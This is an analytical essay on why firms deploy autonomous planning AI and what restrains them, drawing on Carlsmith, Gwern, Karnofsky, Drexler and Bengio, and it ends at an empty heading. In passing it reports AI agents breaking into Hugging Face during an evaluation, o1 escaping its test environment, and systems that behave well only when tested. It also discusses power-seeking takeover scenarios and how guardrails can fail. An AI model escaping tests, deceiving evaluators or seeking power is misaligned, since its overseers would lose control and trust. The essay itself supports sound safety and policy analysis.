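# Economic incentives to deploy autonomous planning AI systems, and what restrains their deployment

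## What planning systems are and what a decision to deploy them weighs

Autonomous planning systems are AI systems that plan how to reach an objective and carry out the plan, using a model of the world to predict the result of each step. Companies sell them as "agents", and customers use them to write software, operate web browsers and run office procedures with little human involvement. Developers often have reason to release such a system before they know how it will behave in every situation. Running costs, legislation, state control and public or ethical objections restrain deployment. People who study AI disagree about whether these restraints prevent deployment or only delay it.

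The disagreement matters outside the software industry because an argument about catastrophe depends on it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) argued in six steps that AI systems might permanently take power from humanity. One step is that people will have strong incentives to build and deploy powerful planning systems. If that step is false, the argument fails, however dangerous the systems would be if deployed.

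### Planning, strategic awareness and APS systems

In Carlsmith's terms, a system engages in agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make plans for reaching an objective and then carries them out. The model must represent how actions cause outcomes, and the system must use it to choose actions whose outcomes rate well by some criterion. His standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. He counts a system as planning, whatever its internal mechanism, if an observer can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it plans this way.

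This definition is broad. The objective may last only as long as one task, several simpler programs may together make up a planner, and a system that can only answer questions may still qualify. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, counts, and so do various self-driving cars, as far as Carlsmith understands them. Thermostats and balls rolling downhill do not count. A language model that writes a business plan on request does not qualify on that basis alone, because it would have to choose its words for their effects. Carlsmith leaves open the case of AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft over long stretches with great skill, because skilled play does not prove that the program represents the distant consequences of its moves.

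Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI developer Anthropic, is a current product that plans. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a loop of gathering information, acting and checking the result. When told to fix failing tests, the program runs them, reads the errors, finds and edits the relevant files, and runs the tests again. It can take dozens of actions in sequence and adjust its approach as results come in. The user supplies the objective and, according to Anthropic's web page *Claude Code*, keeps control over which code goes into the finished product.

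Depending on a setting, the same program can mostly give advice or act with little human review, meaning checks by a person before or after a step takes effect. In "Plan" mode, it explores and proposes a plan without editing the source files. In "Auto" mode, a classifier, a second program that sorts actions by risk, reviews most steps and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the user.

Plenty of valuable AI does no planning. Since February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run a learned weather model called AIFS alongside its older physics-based one. AIFS learned from past weather, and it uses the current state of the atmosphere to compute how the weather will develop (ECMWF, 2025). It beats the best physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20 per cent, and uses about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. ECMWF issues the forecasts four times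 a day, for up to 15 days ahead. AIFS has a very good model of the world within its narrow subject, but it doesn't choose actions or prefer one kind of weather to another. The people who use its forecasts, such as wind farm operators, do the planning.

Products on the Claude Code side of this line are now common. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 of them as of the end of 2025: 12 chat applications with tools, 5 agents that work through a browser or directly on a device, and 13 platforms for business workflows. To be included, a product had to pursue high-level goals through long-term planning, adapt to new tasks and act on a computer with limited oversight. In practice, a product met the planning requirement if it could make three tool calls in a row without step-by-step instructions, which is a low bar. The requirement to act, however, excludes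 question-answering systems that Carlsmith would include. The index also leaves out specialised agents and anything a company uses only internally, so it doesn't cover all the planning systems in use.

Carlsmith worries about planners with two further properties, strategic awareness and advanced capability. A strategically aware system has a world model good enough to predict the effects of gaining or losing power over people and resources. It could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use those predictions in its plans. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game of Go. A system with advanced capability outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion, to the point of almost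 fully automating them. Carlsmith calls a system with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness an APS system.

It is hard to tell from its documentation whether a product like Claude Code is an APS system. Carlsmith observed that training a system on large amounts of internet text is a poor way to keep it ignorant of its strategic situation, but a system meets his definition only if it uses that knowledge in its plans. Sales figures and customer surveys are therefore evidence about planning systems in general, and about APS systems only to the extent that the same incentives apply.

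### Deployment, intended and otherwise

Carlsmith uses "deployment" for the point at which a system leaves development and testing and gains influence in the world. Selling a system is one way to deploy it. A system that only gives advice also counts as deployed once people follow that advice. Deployment is often gradual. For example, OpenAI first opened its language model GPT-3 to some users and later offered wider but still limited access.

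Using a planning system inside the company that built it also counts as deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long-running tasks, which no customer had used, showed failures in limited internal use that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

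California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on the most capable AI models, defines "deploy" more narrowly, as making such a model available to a third party (text reproduced by Counsel Stack). That definition excludes internal use, but the statute still covers it. The definition of catastrophic risk, as given in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists "use" separately from "deployment", and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that a company must explain its safeguards before using a frontier model extensively in-house. Below, "deployment" has Carlsmith's wider sense.

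Holding back a release lowers a company's risk but does not remove it, because a system can also affect the world while its developers still believe they are testing it. Carlsmith calls this "unintentional deployment", in which a system meant to stay inside a training environment breaks out or otherwise gains influence without anyone deciding to release it. The idea was speculative in 2021, but in July 2026 OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber-security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as the evaluation organisation METR reported that August. OpenAI later acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

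### What the decision weighs

An incentive to deploy is anything that makes deployment worthwhile for whoever decides. Carlsmith includes the case where a planning system is merely the cheapest way to get a result. In his comparison, if people pay for tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would happily take fireproof ones. On this definition, there may be an incentive to deploy planning systems because they are useful, because current training methods favour them, or because planning emerges in sophisticated systems without anyone intending it.

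To see how incentives lead to a decision, Carlsmith imagines a company, laboratory or government that has a system it can deploy, test further, retrain or scrap. He supposes that the system will in fact seek power in ways its makers did not intend, and asks why anyone would deploy it.

People may deploy an unsafe planning system because they do not know it is unsafe. They may have tested it too little, with weak tools, or under conditions unlike those of real use. They may have no experience of how such systems fail, or may reason badly about the evidence they have. A capable system might also deceive them by behaving well in tests so that it gets deployed.

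The rest of the decision depends on what the deciders stand to gain and lose. The benefits Carlsmith lists are profit, power (for the deciders, their company or their country), help with social problems such as disease, prestige, and the thrill of scientific progress. Deciders with rivals may also need to keep up with them, or want to stop someone else from deploying first. A system can provide some of these benefits even if it later misbehaves. One that will cause trouble in two years can earn money until then, and its owners may expect to contain the trouble when it comes. But an unsafe product may be unusable or fail to sell, and failures bring legal, regulatory and reputational losses. A large enough failure could injure the deciders or their families. The deciders may also care about the harm to everyone else.

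Carlsmith combines these factors in a diagram, and he warns that real deciders need not calculate anything. A formula keeps the main parts. Deploy if

**p·B + (1 − p)·(b − C) > W**

Here p is the chance that the system behaves well, B the benefit if it does, b the remaining benefit if it misbehaves, and C the cost of the misbehaviour. W is the value of waiting or doing something else instead. B and b are net of ordinary running costs. The formula is crude because it treats misbehaviour as a single event with a fixed cost, while real failures range from trivial to ruinous.

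### A worked example

A hypothetical company believes that its system has a 99 per cent chance of behaving well. The system would bring in $100 million if it behaved well, and $60 million before anyone stopped it if it misbehaved. A failure would cost the company $500 million in lawsuits and lost customers, and would cost society as a whole, including the company, $50 billion. The example assumes for now that waiting has no value.

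| | Company's own reckoning (C = 500) | Society's reckoning (C = 50,000) |
|---|---|---|
| System behaves: 0.99 × 100 | +99.0 | +99.0 |
| System misbehaves: 0.01 × (60 − C) | −4.4 | −499.4 |
| Total | **+94.6** | **−400.4** |

The company deploys, which is the right choice on its own figures. The gap between the columns is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker. Here other people would bear 49,500 of the damage, and a 1 per cent chance of that is an expected loss of 495, which is the difference between the two totals. The company can reach this result without malice or recklessness. With these payoffs, it gains from deploying at any p above about 81.5 per cent, while society gains only above about 99.8 per cent.

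Carlsmith compares the problem with carbon emissions, where the emitter also bears little of the harm to society. But he notes that climate damage is delayed and spread across many people, whereas a grave AI failure could harm its own makers immediately, which gives them a selfish reason to be careful. That reason weakens when each deployment adds only a little to the total danger. If a hundred companies each deploy a system with an independent 99 per cent chance of behaving well, the probability that at least one misbehaves is 63 per cent.

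Externalities can also favour deployment. The example assumes that society gains no more than the company does from a system that works. If the system designed a vaccine, patients would gain far more than the company could charge them. If society's B rose from 100 to about 505 and nothing else changed, society's total would also turn positive. The claim that private incentives lead to too much deployment therefore depends on the relative size of the outside harms and benefits, and needs evidence on both.

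### Which term each restraint changes

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, raises the company's C towards society's. It can deter deployment without raising C all the way. In the example, the company's total falls to zero once C reaches 9,960, about a fifth of the social cost. But a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so if this one is worth 2,000, it will deploy no matter how much the courts might award. Bad publicity also raises C, and it lowers B if customers stay away from the start. C is also higher when the people deciding care about strangers, because they count part of the strangers' loss as their own.

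Testing improves the estimate of p, the chance of good behaviour. If the true chance is 80 per cent but the company believes it is 99, its expected result is −8 even at a private cost of 500, so a purely selfish company would want to know the true figure. A test helps only if it resembles later use. OpenAI drew this lesson from its paused model, concluding that evaluations should match the length and variety of tasks in real use. A system that behaves well only when tested would defeat testing as a restraint, because it would raise the company's estimate without changing the true chance.

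Testing takes time, so the decision also depends on W. Suppose a delay for tests and repairs would raise p from 99 to 99.9 per cent. The company's total would rise by 4.86, so it will accept the delay only if it loses less than that in sales. The same delay is worth about 450 to society. A rival about to launch makes waiting more expensive, which lowers W just when the others might have used the time.

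Other restraints reduce the benefits. Export controls, which forbid transfers to foreign customers without a licence, shrink the market and so lower both B and b. Expensive computing power also lowers both. Human review lowers C, because a person can stop a harmful step, but it also lowers B, because the reviewer must be paid and works more slowly than the system.

A ban removes the option to deploy and leaves only W, whatever the value of p. This protects society when companies misjudge their systems, but it also prevents worthwhile deployments when they judge correctly. After the repairs just described, deployment would be worth about +50 to society, which would lose that value under a ban. Prior approval, under which nobody may release a system until an authority agrees, is meant to block the system at 99 per cent and pass the one at 99.9. The authority then has to estimate p itself and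 distinguish a system that fails once in a hundred times from one that fails once in a thousand.

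## The case that usefulness and rivalry will lead to wide deployment

Carlsmith expects people to feel a strong pull towards deploying planning systems, and several other writers agree. In the formula above, they think that planning raises B, the benefit of a system that works, and that rivals lower W, the value of waiting. They think this pressure will last, though restraints may hold it back for a while or in some places.

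### Why developers would build planners

Carlsmith assumes that people will want to automate science, engineering, business strategy and similar work. He then gives three reasons to expect that they will do it with systems that plan and have strategic awareness: usefulness, available techniques and accident.

Planning is useful when someone wants a particular outcome in complicated, unfamiliar surroundings and cannot tolerate many failed attempts. Bringing a product to market and running a scientific experiment are both tasks of this kind. Their subtasks, such as gathering information or dividing up resources, often have the same structure. Strategic awareness helps because the work involves other people. A system that negotiates with suppliers, for example, does better if it can predict what they will do and assess what leverage each side has.

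Carlsmith thinks planning is useful even in systems that only answer questions. A system that makes forecasts may do better if it plans which data to look at and which lines of reasoning to follow. So a customer who wants only a forecast may still have a reason to buy a system that plans.

A company that combines simpler programs to avoid building a planner may end up with one anyway. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive this way. One program proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, another predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and another divides the chosen plan into tasks. The system counts as a planner because the programs together pursue higher earnings within the law, even though none does so alone. A manager could make the legal and ethical judgement instead, which Carlsmith thinks could be a useful check, but he expects pressure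 to replace the manager as the rest of the system gets faster.

The argument from available techniques is that developers may use planners even for jobs that do not need planning, such as sorting invoices. Developers may lack training data for most useful tasks, which makes it hard to build a separate program for each. It may be cheaper to train one system that picks up new tasks quickly, and the best way to get such a system may be to train a planner with broad knowledge of the world and then adapt it.

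Developers could also create planning systems unintentionally. If planning helps a program to predict text, a sufficiently capable text predictor might come to plan internally, and its developers might not be able to tell. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the stronger claim that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, whatever the engineers would prefer. It cites OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. In that episode, o1 found a route to its goal that nobody had laid out. This is weaker evidence that planning arises by accident, because o1 was already working on an assigned task.

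Carlsmith puts most weight on usefulness. He writes that he would find it a substantial comfort if APS systems turned out not to be uniquely useful. His example of flammable tables helps explain why, since a cheap fireproof material would end the incentive to make them. Likewise, if planners are merely the cheapest systems to build, or if planning is a side effect, a better technique could end the incentive to build them and customers would lose nothing. But if customers are paying for the planning itself, it has no such substitute, and giving up planners would mean giving up some of what AI can offer.

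Carlsmith is also cautious about how much planning any given task needs. People plan when they drive or play strategy games, but his impression is that predictions that machines must do the same have a poor record. Self-driving cars, for example, manage with little broad understanding of their surroundings. Someone arguing naively from usefulness would also conclude that squirrels are planning for the winter when they bury nuts.

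Writing complex code was another of his examples, because it was unclear in 2021 whether models like GPT-3 planned when they did it. Claude Code does plan, which suggests that planning helps with repairing a whole program, even if a model can write a short piece of code without it. Other designs might also be able to do the job.

### Buyers want results

An obvious reply to Carlsmith is that people could build AI that only gives advice, and act on it themselves. Holden Karnofsky, who proposed this "tool AI" in 2011, said that tools and agents differ in the final step. Both calculate which action would score best by some criterion, but a tool displays the answer, while an agent carries it out. Google Maps is a tool in this sense, because it suggests a route and the driver decides whether to take it.

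In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argued that tool AIs would lose out to AI agents, partly because customers want results rather than advice. A traveller wants to arrive, not just to get directions, and an investor would rather have the profit than an excellent tip about which stock to hold for a few microseconds.

Keeping a person in the process also limits its speed. Gwern appeals to Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, even an infinitely fast program can only double the firm's speed. If the person takes a share h of the original time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast.

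As a program gets faster, its owner gains more by removing human review. Suppose a program takes 60 minutes to do a task and a reviewer then takes 10. Dropping the review makes the process 17 per cent faster. If a better program needs only 6 minutes, dropping the same review makes the process 2.7 times as fast, although the review may be as necessary as before. The incentive is strongest where speed earns money, as in trading, and weaker in drug trials, where the pace depends on how quickly patients respond.

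The human reviewer may also stop being useful. Gwern recounts that in "advanced chess", where people play with the aid of a program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, players increasingly won by exploiting mistakes made by the opposing program's human partner, some as trivial as a wrong mouse click.

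Chess favours this argument because every game has a clear result and players soon notice when the human is making things worse. A business can find it much harder to tell whether a human reviewer is helping. A reviewer who prevents one disaster in ten years looks like a pure cost in the other nine. Gwern mentions the trading firm Knight Capital and observes that in such a fast business, losses can mount before people work out what has gone wrong.

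Gwern's other reason is that agents learn better, because they can choose their own data and computations. For example, a program might have to find the temperature at which a component fails, to within a thousandth of the possible range. It would need roughly 1,000 tests at random temperatures. If it could choose each temperature after seeing the last result, it could test the middle of the remaining range every time and would need about 10 tests, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024. For an error of size ε, the number of tests falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

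Other problems are almost impossible to solve without this freedom to experiment. A robot arm that moves at random rarely grips anything, so a record of random movements contains almost no successes to learn from. A program that can try a movement, keep what worked best and try again makes progress. AlphaGo reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

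Gwern adds that a good enough agent should never do worse than a tool, since it can always just give answers. This assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help. He grants that these methods are harder to build and can need much more computation to train. A developer with a limited budget might therefore get better results from a tool.

The learning argument has a larger gap, because many of the things Gwern counts as actions fall well short of making plans in the world. Examples are giving more weight to some parts of an input and adjusting the size of each correction during training. A weather model could do both with no objective beyond an accurate forecast. The argument is therefore a good reason to let programs choose their data and computations, but a weaker reason to let them send emails or spend money. To justify emails and spending, Gwern has to rely on his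 expectation that buyers will prefer agents unless agents are considerably worse. He accepts that regulation or fear of rare disasters might slow or even stop adoption.

### Forecasts from 2023 and what followed

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) made a wider forecast in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, in which profit is only one of several pressures. They treat agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency if people tell it less about how to reach its goal, and if it affects the world without a person in between, acts as though pursuing a measurable objective, and plans further ahead. A system that finds the papers on a subject and writes the literature review by itself has more agency than a search engine, which has little.

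"Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" (Chan et al., 2023) argues that companies are likely to profit from more agentic systems because these need fewer people and may find solutions that people would miss. Its example is AlphaGo's 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol, which looked confusing at the time. It also argues that armies are likely to want an advantage over enemies whose decisions wait for humans. The other reasons it lists are scientific curiosity and prestige, a lack of regulatory barriers, and "emergent agency", meaning agency that appears as models improve without anyone designing it. To show how this might happen, it cites the finding that language models reason much better over several steps when the user tells them to think step by step.

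Curiosity and prestige can drive development even when a system loses money. Chan and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", although he believed that political systems would use AI to terrorise people. High costs or poor sales would do less to restrain someone motivated by discovery than someone seeking profit.

The commercial part of the forecast has held up well. In 2023 Chan and colleagues could point to AutoGPT, which chained calls to the language model GPT-4, and to ACT-1, a system still in development that was meant to carry out tasks such as buying an item online from a single command. By the end of 2025 Staufer and colleagues could list 30 agent products under criteria that a demonstration would not meet. But companies designed these products to plan, so the list is not evidence of emergent agency.

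The forecast about regulation has proved less accurate. Chan and colleagues saw no clear possibility of regulation in the near future. In 2025 California enacted SB 53, and the European Union now has a code of practice for general-purpose AI models under its AI Act. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the research organisation Apollo Research, say both include duties to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of an AI system. Companies have still kept releasing agents, so deployment did not depend on an absence of regulation.

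In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), Bowman, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, named software engineering and business strategy as areas where agents were likely to be deployed first. He reasoned that both combine measurable outcomes, a need for flexible planning, and relatively flexible standards and regulations.

Bowman was right about software. Claude Code fits his description closely, since a program's tests give the agent a measurable result to work towards. The evidence on business strategy is thinner. Many products on the same list handle business workflows, but carrying out an office procedure is very different from deciding what a company should do. Bowman also expected agents to make simple errors more often, because their own actions would put them in situations their developers had not foreseen. He thought these errors would make them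 useless in some settings.

Stix and colleagues expect the incentives to keep growing. They predict that companies and governments will want to use more capable systems for work that is now too complex or costly for AI, and will give those systems wider permissions. This is again a forecast, but it concerns a part of deployment that counts of products don't measure. A company that has already deployed a coding assistant must still decide whether to let it change files without asking. Each such permission extends deployment, and companies grant the next one more easily when the assistant has worked well so far.

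### Why danger might not deter

Carlsmith considers the objection that people won't use unsafe AI systems, just as they would stop flying if engineers could not build planes that stayed in the air. He accepts this for systems that fail in obvious ways. For example, nobody will make money from a house-cleaning robot that kills the cat. He is more worried about systems that prove useful in testing while their safety is still unknown.

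It takes much less evidence to show that a system is useful than to show that it is safe. One working vaccine design shows that a system can design a vaccine, but no practical number of good results shows that it will never do serious harm. If a system passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, the result rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 0.3 per cent. If customers used that system a million times a day, it could still fail about 3,000 times daily. Even this estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system does not behave better when tested.

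Developers may not know what a model can do when they release it. Bowman gives the example of GPT-3, which solves hard problems better when it writes out its reasoning. Researchers discovered this several months after the model's broad release.

Differences between developers add to the danger. Carlsmith expects more and more organisations to be able to build APS systems, and they will differ in how careful they are, how much they trust their own tests and how much they stand to gain. Suppose 20 developers each have a system too dangerous to deploy, and each has a 95 per cent chance of recognising this. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one deploys is 64 per cent, compared with 23 per cent if there are only five developers. Carlsmith compares this with the winner's curse. The first developer to deploy may be the one who most underestimated the risk, just as the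 winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

This result depends heavily on the 20 developers judging independently. If they all relied on the same test and reached the same verdict, the chance of a mistaken deployment would be 5 per cent again. Shared standards could therefore help even if they made no single developer more careful, though a flaw in the test would then lead all of them to the same mistake.

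Rivalry can also make careful developers less careful. Safety work takes time away from making a system more capable, so developers who skimp on it may pull ahead. The others can cut their own safety work to keep up, which puts more pressure on everyone else, or they can keep to their standards and see less careful developers end up with the most powerful systems. Carlsmith notes that responsible developers may also have better access to money and talent, which could offset some of this pressure.

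### The engineered chimpanzees

To show how usefulness could lead people to accept a known danger, Carlsmith imagines that scientists create chimpanzees much cleverer than humans. The scientists keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for designing vaccines, cures for cancer, clean energy technology and winning political strategies. The chimpanzees have no wish to help people for its own sake, and would seize power if that brought them more of these rewards.

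Then a pandemic begins, and everyone knows that the chimpanzees could quickly design a vaccine. Carlsmith thinks the pressure to use them would be very strong. Politicians and companies would also want their help, and those who refused it would lose to those who accepted it. As people relied on them for more and more, the chimpanzees would eventually be in a position to gain from seizing power.

The analogy explains human motives well. People don't have to be ignorant or wicked for it to hold, because they can know that the chimpanzees are dangerous and still want the vaccine. The chimpanzees can also gain influence without leaving the laboratory, by supplying designs and strategies that people act on, which counts as deployment in Carlsmith's sense.

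But the story assumes that only the chimpanzees can design the vaccine. If a program without goals of its own could do it, nobody would have to take the risk, and the researcher Eric Drexler is among those who think that narrower systems could meet most such needs. The story is also persuasive largely because it involves an emergency. People might accept a grave danger to end a pandemic but not to gain a routine benefit such as faster invoicing.

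Chimpanzees also have appetites that their keepers did not choose. Carlsmith makes a related point against an older comparison, in which humans are to AI as chimpanzees are to humans. He notes that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people control many aspects of how they build AI. This objection applies less to the engineered chimpanzees, since scientists made them, but the scientists' failure to make them helpful is part of the story's premise. Whether AI developers will fail in the same way is a separate step in Carlsmith's argument, which the analogy cannot establish.

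Software is also easier to distribute and adjust than an animal. A company can copy a program far faster than a laboratory can raise a chimpanzee, so millions of customers could face pressure to use it at once. The company can also edit the program, restrict its permissions or withdraw access, as OpenAI did when its long-running model misbehaved in internal use. These measures work best when people notice the trouble early and the program has not copied itself elsewhere.

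Carlsmith thinks rivalry need not ruin safety. Drug companies compete fiercely to be first but have not raced to the bottom on safety, possibly because market forces, regulation and liability have kept minimum standards high enough. This is only partly reassuring for AI, because drug companies generally need an authority's approval before they can sell a new medicine. Carlsmith's example of the opposite outcome is carbon emissions, where market forces, regulation and liability have not given emitters enough reason to stop.

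## The case that most of the value needs no autonomous planner

Buyers would feel less pressure to deploy planners if a different kind of system could give them most of what they want. In the formula above, W includes the value of using such an alternative. The hypothetical company expected $94.6 million from its planner after allowing for failures, so a harmless advice-only product worth $95 million would have been the better choice, even counting only the company's own gains and losses. Several writers think such alternatives exist for most of the work people want from AI.

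### Tools as the default

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky criticised a charity that wanted to work out how to give a superhuman agent goals compatible with human values. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent even if 100 experts had checked the design, and he asked why anyone needed to build an agent at all. He observed that practically all software could run as a tool, so people should expect advanced AI to run that way too. For example, Watson, which competed on the quiz show Jeopardy!, could just as easily display its top answers with a score for each.

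A tool would show the likely intermediate outcomes and some alternatives along with its recommended action. It may misinterpret the question and rank the wrong option first. But Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive the user deliberately, because its instructions give it no goal that the user would advance by following its advice.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) explained that whether this holds depends on how developers score the advice. Suppose an adviser can recommend a plan worth 100 that the client has a 50 per cent chance of accepting, or one worth 80 with a 90 per cent chance. If developers train it to maximise results, it will recommend the worse plan, which has an expected value of 72 (0.9 × 80) against 50 (0.5 × 100) for the better one. It can also raise its score by exaggerating. If they instead train it on what a plan would be worth once adopted, it will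 recommend the better plan and gain nothing from persuasion. Drexler warned that competition for users may still favour the first kind of adviser, because developers gain from advice that people like to hear.

Karnofsky's proposal also requires a program to work out the best action before anyone carries it out. Claude Code's "Plan" mode does this, so the idea is still used with language models. This approach works less well when each step depends on the result of the one before. If a program that repairs software were a pure tool, its user would have to run the tests and report the results before each new edit.

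Karnofsky answered a similar objection, that a tool might need to take actions to collect data. He would allow it a fixed set of safe actions, such as Google queries, and he thought people could stop reviewing steps that had proved reliable. This is sensible, but it is also how a tool gradually becomes an agent. Once enough steps are exempt from review, the product's safety depends on which ones a person still reviews.

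Another objection was that people racing for power would build agents anyway. Karnofsky replied that anyone that reckless would ignore the charity's safety theories too, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. That is a fair answer to the charity, but it gives up a good deal if used against Carlsmith, because Karnofsky accepts that some people will want agents even when good tools exist.

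### An economy of services

Drexler extended the argument from single programs to a whole economy. He reasoned that people value AI for what it does for them, such as driving a car, proving a theorem or designing a spacecraft, and that no single service needs every skill. A changing economy needs a way to develop new skills on demand, and AI could provide that as another service by automating the research and engineering that produce new AI systems. Customers could then get any capability they wanted without anyone building one general agent that pursues its own goals and rewrites itself.

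Drexler illustrated this with engineering design. One program discusses with the customer what to build, and another turns the conversation into technical specifications. Others generate candidate designs, simulate them and score them against the requirements. The customer sees the results, changes the requirements and picks a design. A general agent would have to do all of this work internally, so he thought that putting it into one opaque system would save no work. Separate programs are also easier to test, replace and check against competing programs.

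Drexler expected competition to keep these programs focused on their tasks, since a program that spends computing power on anything else wastes money. He also saw human oversight as part of the product in design work, because the aim is to make what people want. Law and professional rules often require people to oversee biomedical experiments and treatment, and he thought AI could help them by describing each proposal's likely effects on people.

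Drexler's argument is strongest against agents that are general, self-modifying and free to pursue open-ended goals. He counted bounded agents among the AI services he described, and Claude Code, which takes on a task and stops when it is done, fits that category fairly well. Carlsmith notes that many of Drexler's arguments concern self-improving or unbounded agents, while Carlsmith's own definition of planning also covers systems with short, limited objectives. Drexler could therefore be right about what customers need even if companies sell large numbers of systems that Carlsmith would count as planners.

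Drexler also admitted that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that interactions between services might produce unintended agent-like behaviour. He thought that people who build highly adaptive agents to pursue open-ended goals, such as making money, pose an especially difficult problem. He also thought that someone would probably build a general agent unless others actively prevented it, because so many people want to. People could therefore build one out of curiosity or ambition, even if the market did not need it.

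### What specialisation can replace

Carlsmith accepts several reasons for doubting that planners will dominate. He grants that translating languages, classifying proteins and predicting how people will respond do not seem to require planning, at least at the performance levels reached by 2021, and that most of the work that confers power might not require it either. The weather model AIFS supports this point, since it outperforms older methods without choosing actions.

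Carlsmith also grants that developers can optimise a specialised system for one job, and that such a system may be safer. A system that is skilled at one kind of scientific research but cannot hack or manipulate people seems much less dangerous than a general one, and about as useful for curing cancer. Some buyers may choose other designs because they consider planners dangerous, or because they worry about the planners' moral status. Carlsmith thinks it is possible that APS systems will never matter very much.

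He still expects general systems to have a market, and gives the iPhone as an example. Its torch and camera are worse than the best separate torch and camera, but people carry the phone because having everything in one device is convenient. Similarly, a customer may prefer one assistant for email, scheduling and travel to three that need coordinating. A factory that changes its products often may want robots that can adapt without being replaced.

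In 2021 Carlsmith treated the fact that most existing systems did not plan as a further clue in favor of this view. The clue is weaker now that companies sell agents for programming, browsing and office work, but it still supports the same conclusion. Counting agent products doesn't measure how much of AI's value comes from planning, because the count leaves out forecasts and translations, which can be worth a great deal.

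### A chief executive in four parts

Carlsmith's automated chief executive directly tests Drexler's picture, because its four specialised programs plan only when combined. The earnings forecasts provide a model of how actions lead to outcomes, and the rule that picks the highest-earning acceptable plan provides an objective. Carlsmith stresses that the company would have deliberately designed the combination to plan.

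The combination can also select an unacceptable plan without any of its programs aiming to evade the safeguard. Suppose some unacceptable plans would earn more than any acceptable one, and the program that filters out illegal and unethical plans wrongly passes 2 per cent of them, independently of each other. If the program that proposes plans finds 20 such plans, there is a 33 per cent chance that at least one passes the filter and is chosen. If a better program finds 200, the chance rises to 98 per cent, even though the filter is just as accurate.

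Drexler's design service has much the same structure, since it also generates, simulates and scores designs. But its objective is limited to one product, and a person chooses the design before anyone builds it. A manager could check the automated chief executive's plans in the same way, though Carlsmith cautions that this makes a difference only if the manager's judgement constrains what the system does. If the manager approves every plan, the check causes delay and adds very little safety.

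### Answers without aims

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would keep the world model and leave out the planning. It would combine a world model, which generates theories that explain the available data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Its output is a probability, for example that a statement is true or that an event will happen, given the question and its context.

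Developers would train a Scientist AI to explain what it observes, rather than to achieve goals by acting as an agent does. Its training objective would not depend on what happens in the world after it answers. This matters because a prediction can make itself come true. For example, a forecast that a candidate will win an election may win that candidate votes. To remove any reward for such influence, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system to predict a world in which it does not exist or has no effect.

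They want this design to replace the industry's current plan of building general agents for almost every human task. They argue that probabilities are enough to design scientific experiments. Imagine two theories that are equally likely to be true. An experiment with the same predicted result under both would not help researchers choose between them. If a second experiment has a 90 per cent chance of a positive result under one theory and a 10 per cent chance under the other, a positive result would raise the first theory's probability from 50 to 90 per cent. The system can identify the second experiment, and people can decide whether to run it.

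This partly answers Gwern's argument that agents learn better because they choose their own data. A Scientist AI could name the next temperature at which to test a component, and a technician could run the test. Ten well-chosen tests would require ten visits to the bench, which is little extra work if each test takes a day anyway. Relying on a person to run each test is a much greater burden in programming, where a test takes seconds and a program may need hundreds.

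The same system could act as a guardrail for agents built by others. Before each action, the guardrail would estimate the probability of various harms and block the action if the risk exceeded a limit set by people. Setting that limit is difficult. If an agent takes a million actions a day and the guardrail allows every action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, the agent could still cause nearly one serious harm a day.

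*AI and World Models* (2026) points out that a guardrail with a veto over harmful actions would have to forecast the human social world as well as the physical one, including how people might react to a message or a bank transfer. A system with that knowledge would have much of what Carlsmith means by strategic awareness, so its safety would depend on its developers keeping planning out. Bengio and colleagues propose safeguards against hidden agency. They also argue that more computing power would make the system both safer and more accurate, because it would bring the system closer to the single best solution of its training problem.

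A guardrail sold as a product might increase the number of agents in use. Bengio and colleagues hope it would allow people to deploy agents safely, and it could do a human reviewer's job without the salary or delay. That would be a good result if the guardrail worked, but the Scientist AI would then be used alongside agents more than in place of them.

The proposal is still a research plan, so its commercial case is a prediction. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to pursue the plan, with about $30 million from donors. To show that buyers can do without agents, LawZero would need a system that buyers choose over agents for the same work.

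### The person in the middle

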